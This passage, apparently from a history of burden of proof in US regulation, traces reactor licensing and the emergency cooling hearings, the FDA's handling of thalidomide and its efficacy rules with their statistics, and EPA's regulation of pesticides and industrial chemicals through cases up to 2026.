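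The AEC granted a construction permit that August, by three votes to one. It called the permit "conditional" because the company still had to resolve the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit at this stage, but he feared that waiting "might delay a very important program". AEC chairman Lewis Strauss had told Congress in June that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. When the governor of Michigan asked for the committee's report, the AEC refused. Anderson used the Price-Anderson Act to make the committee's reports public and require a hearing on every reactor application.

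Three labour unions challenged the permit, and a federal appeals court set it aside. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The majority held that Congress had intended a step-by-step process. At the construction stage, the AEC needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type proposed could operate safely at the site. It could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied for an operating licence. It also did not need "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city.

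Justice Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Black. He read the Act as requiring the full safety finding before construction, because it applied that requirement to licence applications and treated a construction permit as a licence. The dissenters also argued that once a company had spent millions of dollars on a plant, the AEC would find it hard to refuse an operating licence, because no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that cannot run. The majority answered that the company was building at its own risk, that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment, and that the Court could not assume the AEC would exceed its powers.

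That answer is reasonable as law, but the practical worry remains. Vance's remarks suggest that the fear of delay had influenced the AEC even before construction began. But designers often could not settle every safety question in advance, because they were still running experiments that might change the design. Requiring full proof of safety before construction might have prevented the first plants from being built. The Lake Erie reactor got its operating licence, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted after a loose metal plate blocked the coolant, though nobody was hurt.

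### The emergency cooling hearings

By the late 1960s companies were ordering reactors far larger than any they had run. Operating plants produced about 200 megawatts of electricity or less, and many of the new ones would produce 800 to 1,100. In 1966 the AEC's experts recognised that if the fuel in such a large reactor melted, it might break through the containment building. They called this the China syndrome, after a joke about where the molten fuel would end up. The AEC could no longer rely on containment in a meltdown, when it was most needed.

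A task force advised in 1967 that the remedy was to stop the fuel from melting. That depended on emergency core cooling systems, which pump water into a reactor if a pipe breaks, but there was very little experimental evidence that they would work. The AEC was building a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but the project was years behind schedule, partly because the AEC had diverted money to breeder reactors.

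In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests of emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor. Its electrically heated core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. Applicants for a reactor licence had to show that their emergency cooling systems would work, and this unexpected result cast doubt on the calculations they were using to do so. The tests did not show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

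The AEC tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly. For a time it withheld the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and in June 1971 it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. The Union of Concerned Scientists called them "operationally vague and meaningless". Other critics wanted the AEC to stop licensing and shut the 11 plants then running. Two members of the AEC's own regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had also warned that nobody could predict the performance of emergency cooling systems well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing.

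The AEC opened public hearings in January 1972, hoping to resolve the question for all plants at once. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Scientists from the AEC's laboratories openly disagreed with its position. Wellock reports that opponents accused the AEC of stifling a dissenting witness from its own staff.

The final rule, which the AEC published in January 1974, set numerical limits. An applicant had to calculate that, after even the worst pipe break:

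- the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), compared with 2,300°F in the interim criteria;
- oxidation would consume no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point;
- the reaction between cladding and steam would produce no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
- the core would keep a shape that water could cool, and the cooling would continue for as long as necessary.

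The rule also required pessimistic assumptions. Applicants had to add 20% to the standard estimate of the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown. For one of the two main reactor types, they had to assume that emergency water injected early in the accident was lost through the break, much as it had been in the Idaho tests. These assumptions gave companies a definite target and made their calculations easier to check. The rule did not require a full-scale demonstration, and the Idaho test reactor was still unfinished.

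By then the AEC had lost much of its credibility. It had considered environmental issues at licensing hearings only if one of the parties raised them, which left opponents with much of the burden of production. A federal appeals court rejected that policy in 1971. Later in 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reactor development to a separate agency.

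## 1962 to 1986: drug makers had to prove that drugs work

Reactor designers had to argue from calculations, but drug companies could get better evidence by giving a drug to some patients and not others and comparing the results. Few companies did this well in 1960, and the law did not require it. Under the 1938 Act, the FDA still judged only a new drug's safety and normally had 60 days to object.

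### How the old rules stopped thalidomide

A German company had developed thalidomide, a sleeping pill that Europeans had used since about 1957. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. She recalled in an oral history for the FDA that her supervisors thought sleeping pills would be an easy start.

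Kelsey and her two fellow reviewers all found problems with the application. The clinical evidence consisted of about 30 doctors' reports, many closer to testimonials than studies. Her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, called one section "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Kelsey told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which kept the drug off the market while the company gathered more data. Merrell resubmitted it, and the FDA kept finding gaps before the 60 days ran out.

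In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety, and then asked what the drug might do to a fetus if a woman took it throughout pregnancy. Merrell had studied only its use in late pregnancy. The company offered to print warnings on the label but would not run a new study, and it pressed for approval before Christmas, when sedatives sold best. On 30 November 1961 it told the FDA that the German company was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link to birth defects. Thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies around the world, many of them born with shortened or missing limbs.

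Kelsey said she objected because "there was no evidence that it was safe". She had not predicted these deformities, but her objection was enough because the maker carried the burden of persuasion during the review. If she had missed the first deadline, Merrell could have started selling the drug in November 1960, and the FDA would then have had to show that it was unsafe.

The 1938 rules, however, let companies hand out unapproved drugs for testing with little supervision. Merrell had given the FDA a list of 30 or 40 doctors who were testing thalidomide. In April 1962 the FDA learned that the company had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 doctors, some of whom had heard that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* reports an official count of more than 15,000 people who received the drug,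 about one in five of them women of childbearing age. The FDA eventually traced about 17 affected babies in the United States, roughly half of whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

### Why Congress turned to effectiveness

Thalidomide helped people sleep, so a law requiring proof of effectiveness might not have stopped it. Congress passed such a law because a bill was already under way. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of its high prices. When companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, senators asked how good the research was. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief lawyer, later said the industry had "stepped right into the bear trap". In an interview that Junod quotes, he described company representatives leaving samples with a doctor, who would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and they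 had all got along fine.

In July 1962 a Senate committee approved a bill requiring "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, without defining the term. Then a *Washington Post* article drew attention to thalidomide, President Kennedy asked for stronger provisions, and the committee met again. Kelsey recalled that years of fighting over the law "suddenly melted away". Congress passed the bill unanimously, and it became law on 10 October.

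As in 1938, a disaster helped pass a bill that senators had drafted before it happened. But the disaster and the bill were more closely related than they seem. Kelsey's first complaint about thalidomide had been that Merrell's claims went well beyond its clinical evidence, and Kefauver's witnesses were making the same complaint about drugs in general.

### What the 1962 amendments changed

The most basic change in U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) was to replace notification with premarket approval, so nobody could sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it. The agency had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market.

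The FDA also had to refuse a drug if there was no substantial evidence that it would do what its label claimed. The Act defined substantial evidence as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug worked.

Under this standard, a company could win approval with only a minority of experts on its side. The Senate committee had considered requiring that most experts agree with the company, but decided against it because experts would often disagree. The supporting experts still had to base their opinion on controlled studies, no matter how many doctors liked the drug. Junod reports that the industry did not fully appreciate the importance of this wording when it accepted the compromise. A government lawyer saw it immediately and remarked that the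 wording "gives us all kinds of power".

A third change allowed the FDA to withdraw a drug's approval without having to show that the drug was unsafe. It could do so if new evidence meant that the drug was no longer "shown to be safe", or if new information revealed a lack of substantial evidence that it worked. The company could still demand a hearing, but if there was an imminent hazard, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare could suspend approval before the hearing.

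The provisions on experiments were the most direct response to thalidomide. The FDA could require companies to test a new drug on animals before giving it to people, and to keep records of what happened to those people. Doctors had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless they judged that this was not feasible or was against the patient's interests.

### What a controlled trial adds

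Suppose that 90% of people with a sore throat recover within a week without treatment. A doctor who gives a useless drug to eight of them has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of seeing all eight recover. The doctor and the patients may all sincerely believe in the drug. One of Kefauver's witnesses, the paediatrician Charles May, pointed out that such impressions had kept doctors believing in leeches for hundreds of years.

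A controlled trial supplies the missing comparison. In a British trial published in 1948, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues tested the antibiotic streptomycin as a treatment for tuberculosis. After six months, 51 of the 55 patients on streptomycin were alive, compared with 38 of the 52 patients who had not received it. The evidence for the drug was the difference between the two death rates, 7% and 27%, which nobody could have seen by looking only at the treated patients.

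The comparison is fair only if the groups are alike to begin with. Doctors tend to pick their healthier patients for a new treatment, which makes the treatment look better than it is. Hill's team assigned patients at random, which they could justify because Britain could not afford enough streptomycin for everyone. Many later trials were also double-blind: neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was getting the drug, which kept their hopes from influencing the results. In 1951, one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials still had no control group.

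### The Drug Efficacy Study

Congress also applied the new burden to old drugs. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect on the basis of safety alone, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on sale. Their makers got two years to find substantial evidence that the drugs worked. Congress exempted only drugs that experts already recognised as safe and that no application had covered.

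The FDA did not have enough staff to review so many drugs, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences. *The Drug Efficacy Study* (National Academies, 2013) describes how 180 specialists, in 30 panels, used evidence from the companies, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged each claim separately, so a drug could pass for one disease and fail for another. They rated claims as effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. They also had a rating for drugs that were effective with reservations, and one for mixtures with no substantial reason to think that every ingredient helped.

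The panels reviewed about 16,500 claims and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence. They found only 434 drugs, or about 11%, effective for everything their makers claimed, but rated only about 7% ineffective outright, counting the mixtures. Most drugs were in between, and companies could still run better studies of them. According to an FDA reply to Congress in FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, about 2,225 of roughly 3,400 products, or 65%, had proved effective for at least one use by 1984. The early figures therefore reflect poor evidence more than useless drugs.

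Ineffective drugs were harder to remove from the market than to identify. The main test case was Panalba, a mixture of the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin that the Upjohn Company had sold since 1957. Novobiocin could cause rashes and liver problems, and 30 specialists agreed that the mixture was ineffective as a fixed combination. Upjohn submitted 54 documents, but the FDA found only three partially controlled studies of Panalba and a sister product. The company also pointed out that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed its Panalba products and that patients had received more than 750 million doses.

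In *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch*, a federal appeals court held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not enough to prove that a drug works (Phillips, 1970). This seems right, because no one could tell even from 750 million doses how the same patients would have done on tetracycline alone.

The fight over Panalba led the FDA to spell out what a well-controlled study was. A court struck down its first rules, from 1969, because it had not invited comments, so it issued them again in May 1970. A study now needed:

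- a clear objective;
- a way of choosing patients and assigning them to groups that minimised bias;
- an explanation of how researchers observed the results and limited their own bias;
- a comparison with no treatment, a placebo, an established treatment or, for diseases with a predictable course, earlier patients;
- a summary of how they analysed the data.

Uncontrolled studies could support a controlled one but could not replace it, and the FDA would ignore isolated case reports. It could waive a requirement that did not suit a particular study. The drug industry's trade association sued again, arguing that the rules were too rigid. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*, Latchum (1970) upheld the rules as "minimal requirements for any valid objective study".

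In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that a drug's maker had to show substantial evidence that the drug was effective. The case concerned Lutrexin, which Hynson sold for problems such as premature labour. The Court said that doctors' impressions, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". A company also could not escape the Act by having doctors testify that experts generally recognised its drug as effective, because that recognition had to rest on controlled studies too. The FDA could also apply its findings to copies of a drug. By 1969 there were an estimated five identical or similar products for every drug with an application.

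The Court also let the FDA refuse a hearing to any company that had no qualifying study. This mattered because separate hearings on thousands of drugs would have kept many of them on sale for years. By the end of 1971 the agency had dealt with dozens of requests and found none that justified a hearing. Most of the justices thought, however, that Hynson's evidence deserved at least a hearing.

The review eventually removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations. Old drugs could stay on sale in the meantime, so delay helped their makers. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records final decisions as late as April 2022. In June 2026 it still listed six open proceedings, including one on amphetamines that dates from the 1970s, and the drugs involved may remain on the market.

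### Why two trials

Even a well-run trial can favour a useless drug by luck. Researchers conventionally accept a result if chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time. Half of those false alarms favour the drug, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. If a company must succeed in two independent trials, the chance is

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

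Under the FDA's 1969 rules, a company without positive results from at least two clinical studies could lose a drug's approval without a hearing. Two trials also became the usual requirement for new drugs, though the agency later relaxed it. The Act refers to "investigations" in the plural.

A useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing, but the share of passing drugs that are useless also depends on how many useless drugs companies test. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works.

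| Requirement | Useless drugs that pass | Working drugs that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive trial | 22.5 | 80 | 22% |
| Two positive trials | 0.6 | 64 | 0.9% |

The second trial eliminates nearly all the useless drugs, but it also rules out 16 more of the working ones. Companies can wrongly rule out fewer drugs by enrolling more patients, which costs more.

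The calculation assumes that the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs ten on a useless drug, the chance that at least two come out positive is about 2.5%, or 1 in 40. A company that reported only its successes could appear to have met the standard. The Act required full reports of a company's investigations, which made it harder to hide failed trials from the FDA, but doctors who relied on medical journals had no such protection.

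The two trials must also be independent. If patients can guess from the side effects that they are on the real drug, their expectations may bias both trials in the same direction. If there is a 10% chance of a flaw that would make both trials positive, a useless drug has at least a 10% chance of passing, however unlikely it is to pass by luck. Two positive trials also do not show that the benefit is large or that the drug is free of rare side effects. By the rule of three, if none of 600 treated patients has a particular injury, the trials rule out only a risk above about one in 200.

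### The drug lag

Critics argued that requiring this proof kept good drugs from patients, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the harm in 1973. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States before the amendments and only about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman's statistical model of the earlier period predicted that companies would have kept introducing about 40 a year without the new law. He therefore blamed the law for essentially the whole decline, and estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drugs.

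The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, where approval was easier. He found that between 1962 and 1971, 77 new drugs became available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. He later estimated that practolol, a heart drug that British doctors could prescribe, might have saved 10,000 American lives a year.

Peltzman's forecast is open to doubt because introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and they fell in other countries too. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law was reducing the flow of new drugs, but the law probably made the decline considerably worse. The law had also tightened the rules on animal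 tests and human trials, so the requirement to prove effectiveness was not the only part of it that could have had this effect.

Counting new drugs also gives a useless drug the same weight as a valuable one, and a law against ineffective drugs should reduce the count. Peltzman tried to address this by looking at sales. He reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, and he saw little sign of that. Panalba is a strong counterexample. Upjohn's disputed mixtures brought in more than $30 million a year until the FDA acted, even though the specialists who reviewed them found no good evidence that they worked as claimed. The weak evidence behind most claims suggests that doctors often had no reliable way to find out whether a drug worked. Still, nobody measured how much ineffective drugs had harmed patients, so the benefit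 of removing them is uncertain as well.

Defenders of the amendments often cited thalidomide, although the FDA had stopped it under the older law. Practolol is a better example of harm that Americans avoided. It damaged the eyes and the lining of the abdomen in some patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But caution also delayed a related drug, timolol, which reduced deaths among heart attack survivors. The FDA did not approve it for them until 1981.

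Companies had the least commercial reason to pay for proof when a drug had few potential buyers. In 1975 a survey of nearly the whole research-based industry found almost no American work on new epilepsy drugs, partly because expected sales were too small to cover the cost of development. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offered tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for drugs against rare diseases. In 1984 Congress let companies recover some of the patent time they lost to trials and FDA review. Both laws helped companies cover the cost of producing evidence without changing the standard of proof.

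## 1964 to 2026: pesticides and industrial chemicals under opposite burdens

In 1962, when Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked, pesticide makers could still register a product under protest and sell it over the government's objections. Congress ended this practice in 1964. In the 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), created in 1970, regulated both pesticides and industrial chemicals, but under separate laws. Pesticide makers had to show that their products' risks were acceptable, whereas EPA had to show that the risks of industrial chemicals, such as solvents and flame retardants, were not. Some substances, including formaldehyde, fall under either law depending on their use.

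### Pesticides after 1964

The 1964 amendment let the Secretary of Agriculture refuse to register a pesticide or cancel its registration. A maker that objected could ask for a scientific review and a public hearing, and keep selling in the meantime unless the Secretary suspended the product to prevent an imminent hazard. The department was slow to use even its older powers. In 1968 congressional auditors found that it had referred no violators for prosecution in 13 years.

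The first big test was DDT, an insecticide that lasts for years in soil and builds up in animals along the food chain. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962) had made the public aware of it. The Environmental Defense Fund brought a case, and in January 1971 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the government had to issue a notice of cancellation whenever there was a substantial question about a pesticide's safety. The notice shifted the burden of proving safety to the maker, so critics had to raise a substantial question but did not have to prove harm.

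The DDT hearing lasted seven months and included 125 witnesses. In April 1972 the hearing examiner concluded that DDT was not a cancer hazard to people and that its essential uses should continue. William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, overruled him in June and banned almost all remaining uses from the end of the year. He relied on harm to wildlife, such as thinner eggshells in birds of prey, and on tumours in mice, although nobody had shown that DDT caused cancer in people. Cotton growers, the main users, could switch to methyl parathion, which breaks down much faster but is far more poisonous to the people who spray it. Ruckelshaus delayed the ban to allow time to train them. The examiner and Ruckelshaus had the same evidence and applied the same burden of proof, but they disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

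Congress rewrote the pesticide law later in 1972, and that Act is still in force. Before registering a pesticide, EPA must conclude that it "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects", as the U.S. Supreme Court describes the requirement in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). EPA judges whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the pesticide's costs against its benefits, including the economic ones. A pesticide with a known risk can therefore stay on sale if farmers have nothing better, and can lose its registration when a safer product appears.

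The Washington appeals court ruled that when EPA wanted to take away a registration it had already granted, it first had to present evidence of a risk, which is a burden of production. The maker then had to persuade the agency that the benefits outweighed that risk. The rulings came in cases about aldrin and dieldrin (1975) and heptachlor and chlordane (1976), insecticides from the same chemical family as DDT. Makers had argued that EPA should have to prove its case. By contrast, the 1938 drug law returned the burden to the government once sales had begun.

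In 1975, EPA turned this into a routine procedure called the "rebuttable presumption against registration". If a pesticide met certain criteria, such as causing tumours in laboratory animals, EPA presumed that it should not be on the market. The maker could rebut this by showing that the evidence was wrong, that people's exposure was very low or that the benefits were large enough. The economist Maureen Cropper and her colleagues later examined EPA's decisions on cancer-causing pesticides between 1975 and 1989. They found that EPA was more likely to ban a pesticide if its risks were higher and less likely if its benefits were higher, as the Act intended, but that lobbying by environmental groups and growers also affected the decisions.

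Many older pesticides had never gone through modern tests, yet a company that wanted to sell a nearly identical product needed a full set of data. Congress responded in 1978 by allowing conditional registration, in which EPA lets a company sell a pesticide while it completes the missing studies. This fixed the unfairness by lowering the requirement for newcomers. It also relied on EPA to make sure companies submitted the studies, and in 2013 congressional auditors found that the agency had no reliable system for tracking whether they had.

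In 1988, Congress set deadlines and fees for the old pesticides. Manufacturers of products first registered before November 1984 had to fill the gaps in their data or lose their registrations. EPA sorted the active ingredients into about 610 cases, and some 230 of them ended in cancellation, mostly because no company was willing to pay for the studies and fees. Manufacturers had carried the burden of persuasion for two decades, but it had made little difference until they faced deadlines.

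### From a safe dose in rats to a safe dose in people

Pesticide makers can test their products on animals but cannot deliberately poison people, so regulators need a way to get from one to the other. Researchers give groups of animals different daily doses and find the highest dose that causes no harmful effect. Suppose this is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. EPA then divides it by a series of safety factors:

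1. by 10, because people may be more sensitive than the animals, which leaves 0.5;
2. by 10 again, because some people are more sensitive than others, which leaves 0.05;
3. by 10 again, to protect infants and children, which leaves 0.005.

A child who weighs 15 kilograms could then take in 0.075 milligrams a day. If apples carry 0.5 milligrams of residue per kilogram, the child reaches the limit after 150 grams, or about one apple. Without the third factor, the limit would be about ten apples.

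Two FDA toxicologists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed the first hundredfold margin in 1954. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added the factor for children and a new standard for residues in food, under which EPA must find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's combined exposure through food, drinking water and use at home. EPA considers benefits to farmers when it registers a pesticide, but they count for very little under this standard. EPA can reduce or drop the factor for children if reliable data show that children would still be safe, and it has often done so. If the data are missing, the factor stays, so the maker has a reason to supply them.

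The factors are rules of thumb. If none of 50 rats shows an effect at the "no-effect" dose, the risk at that dose could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. If risk falls in proportion to dose, a 6% risk becomes 6 in 100,000 at a thousandth of the dose, assuming people are no more sensitive than the rats. Toxicologists usually defend the method by assuming that most poisons have a threshold below which they do no harm. For many carcinogens, EPA assumes no threshold and estimates the risk at low doses directly, much as in the disputed benzene calculations.

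### Industrial Bio-Test

All of these calculations depend on the animal tests having actually been done. In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a company in Northbrook, Illinois, ran more than a third of all toxicology tests in the United States, for makers of pesticides, drugs and other products. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, became suspicious of one of its rat studies, and investigators soon found that staff had been inventing results. They had replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it and had reported tests they never ran. A faulty watering system had drenched the cages in one room, which employees called the Swamp, and killed large numbers of animals, and the company's records used the abbreviation "TBD" for "too badly decomposed".

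Government auditors reviewed more than 800 of the laboratory's studies and rejected over 70% of them. A jury convicted three former managers of fraud in 1983. EPA made pesticide companies replace the invalid studies but generally let them keep selling the products while the evidence was missing, which left the public carrying the risk.

The fraud exposed a weakness in putting the burden of production on makers, who need a favourable result and also choose and pay the laboratory. The FDA issued rules on good laboratory practice in 1978, and the EPA did so in 1983. Under these rules, one named scientist must take responsibility for each study, the laboratory must keep its raw data and specimens, a separate quality unit must check the work, and government inspectors can compare the records with the report. The rules made fraud harder, but in the early 1990s investigators found that Craven Laboratories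 in Texas had falsified residue tests for years. The rules also do little about an honest study whose design makes harm hard to detect.

Regulators gave less consideration to other remedies, such as having a public body choose the laboratories and bill the companies. This would have removed most of the conflict of interest with companies still paying for the tests.

### Chlorpyrifos and glyphosate

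Chlorpyrifos shows how long a contested pesticide can stay in use even when the law favours caution. Dow Chemical first registered it in 1965. It kills insects by blocking an enzyme that both insect and human nerves need. In 2000 its makers agreed with EPA to end almost all home use because of the risk to children, but farmers kept spraying it on food crops.

In 2007 two environmental groups petitioned EPA to revoke all the limits that allowed chlorpyrifos residues in food. Researchers at Columbia University reported in 2011 that children with higher exposure before birth had lower IQ scores at age seven. EPA proposed to revoke the limits in 2015 because it could not find them safe. In March 2017, under a new administration, it denied the petition, saying the science was unresolved. The law requires reasonable certainty of no harm, so a federal appeals court in California rejected that reason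 in April 2021, holding that EPA could not leave the limits in place without finding them safe.

EPA then revoked all of them, but growers sued, and in November 2023 another appeals court restored them, holding that EPA should have considered keeping 11 crop uses that its staff had thought might be safe. In December 2024, more than 17 years after the petition, EPA proposed to keep those 11 and revoke the rest. The maker formally carried the burden of persuasion throughout, but use continued until EPA acted, so every delay benefited the maker.

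People who believe a pesticide injured them have also been able to sue its maker in state courts, where they have to prove their case. *Monsanto v. Durnell* closed off much of this route in June 2026. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, as a probable carcinogen, but EPA had repeatedly concluded that it was not likely to cause cancer.

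The Supreme Court ruled seven to two against Durnell. Federal law requires Monsanto to use the label that EPA approved, and forbids states from imposing labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones. According to *Roundup®, FIFRA, and Federal Uniformity* (Aidala, Burchi and Hansen, 2026), the dissenters argued that registration is only prima facie (rebuttable) evidence that a maker has complied with the law. The majority read the prima facie provision as applying to EPA's own enforcement and not to state lawsuits.

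The ruling gives EPA's judgment more weight without making it more reliable. In 2022 an appeals court set aside the agency's latest decision on glyphosate, though the label approval stayed in force. Someone with new evidence can still petition EPA to change a label, manufacturers must report harmful effects they learn about, and EPA must review each registration every 15 years. States can still ban a pesticide outright, so a state may be stricter than EPA about almost everything except the label. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) traces this odd result to the wording of the Act.

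### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covered most chemicals that did not already have their own law. It grandfathered about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce. To restrict one of these, EPA had to show that it presented an unreasonable risk, choose the "least burdensome" remedy that gave enough protection, and support its decision with substantial evidence. Congress itself banned only one group, PCBs, which manufacturers used in electrical equipment.

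EPA also had trouble getting the evidence. It could order a company to test a chemical, but usually only after finding that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", which is hard to show for an untested chemical. Makers of new chemicals had to notify EPA 90 days before starting production but did not have to run any tests. EPA staff often had to guess a chemical's effects from similar, better-known ones.

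Congressional auditors found in 2005 that EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. Only about 15% of the notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data. Even so, EPA had acted more often on new chemicals, taking some action to reduce the risk from more than 3,500 of 32,000.

The courts made OSHA's burden of proof heavier. The 1980 benzene decision required it to show a significant risk before tightening a workplace limit. In 1989 the agency tried to save time by setting limits for 428 substances in one rule. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992, partly because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Many American workplace limits still date from 1971.

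EPA's worst defeat concerned asbestos, which unquestionably causes cancer. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that this would cost $450 million to $800 million and save about 200 lives, or roughly $2 million to $4 million per life. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out most of the ban. The judges had three main objections:

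- EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing but had not properly assessed the options in between, so it could not show that a ban was the least burdensome remedy.
- It had not looked closely enough at the dangers of substitutes. For example, cars might crash more often if brakes without asbestos worked less well.
- Some parts of the ban cost far more than the average. For pipes, shingles and roof coatings, the court calculated $200 million to $300 million for about seven lives, or $30 million to $40 million each. It remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more people over the same period.

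The third objection has some merit, since an average can hide parts of a rule that achieve little. The first did more damage to the law as a whole, because an agency could always have studied another option. EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this power until 2019.

Congress reformed the Act in 2016. EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical before production can start, which changed the system for new chemicals from notification to something close to premarket approval. If EPA has too little information, it must restrict the chemical or prevent its manufacture until it has more. For existing chemicals the burden of persuasion stayed with EPA, but Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement, told the agency to judge risk without considering cost, and made it easier for the agency to order tests. Congress also set deadlines and allowed EPA to charge companies for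 part of the cost of reviews. A stopgap law that President Trump signed on 2 September 2026 extends those fees, according to Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

The reform has not made existing chemicals easy to restrict. In 2024 EPA issued a rule limiting methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers whose fumes have killed dozens of workers. On 15 September 2026, the same New Orleans court that had rejected the asbestos ban struck down both the rule and EPA's finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court found the risk assessment arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence, and said that EPA could not dismiss information in its files without strong justification. A company can therefore still defeat a restriction by finding weaknesses in EPA's case, without showing that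 its chemical is safe.

New chemicals have the opposite problem, because a maker cannot start production while it waits for EPA's decision. Congressional auditors found that EPA met its 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. Richard Engler, a chemist who spoke for an industry coalition at a Senate hearing in March 2026, blamed unclear wording. In his *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (2026), he cited the distinction between "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk and "may present" one, and doubt about how certain EPA has to be.

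Draft bills in both chambers would change that wording. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (January 2026) would let EPA find that a new chemical presents an unreasonable risk only if the risk is "more likely than not" to occur. The Senate draft would replace a requirement that a chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk" with one that it "is not likely to" do so, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026). These small edits would change the standard of proof. A chemical with a 30% chance of being seriously harmful might pass a "more likely than not" test, although few people would want it in their drinking water.

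According to Hill Heat (2026), the House draft would tell EPA not to assume that companies break other safety laws when it evaluates existing chemicals. If a solvent is safe only when employers provide the masks and ventilation the law requires, for example, EPA would need evidence that employers weren't providing them before it could count the extra exposure.

### How much the burden explains

Sachs argued that companies avoid studying their products when the government has to prove harm. The two American regimes offer some support for this. In 1984 the National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, reviewed the toxicity information available for samples of several classes of substances. It found none for 38% of pesticides and their inert ingredients, compared with 78% of industrial chemicals made in large volumes. It had enough data for a complete health assessment of about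 10% of the pesticides and none of those industrial chemicals.

Companies also withheld information suggesting a substantial risk, which the 1976 Act required them to report to EPA. When EPA offered reduced penalties in the 1990s to companies that admitted past failures to report, they submitted more than 10,000 reports. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle charges that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. Its records went back to 1981 and included evidence that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. Under a law that made companies prove safety, DuPont would still have had a reason to hide bad results, but it would also have had to produce evidence that PFOA was safe.

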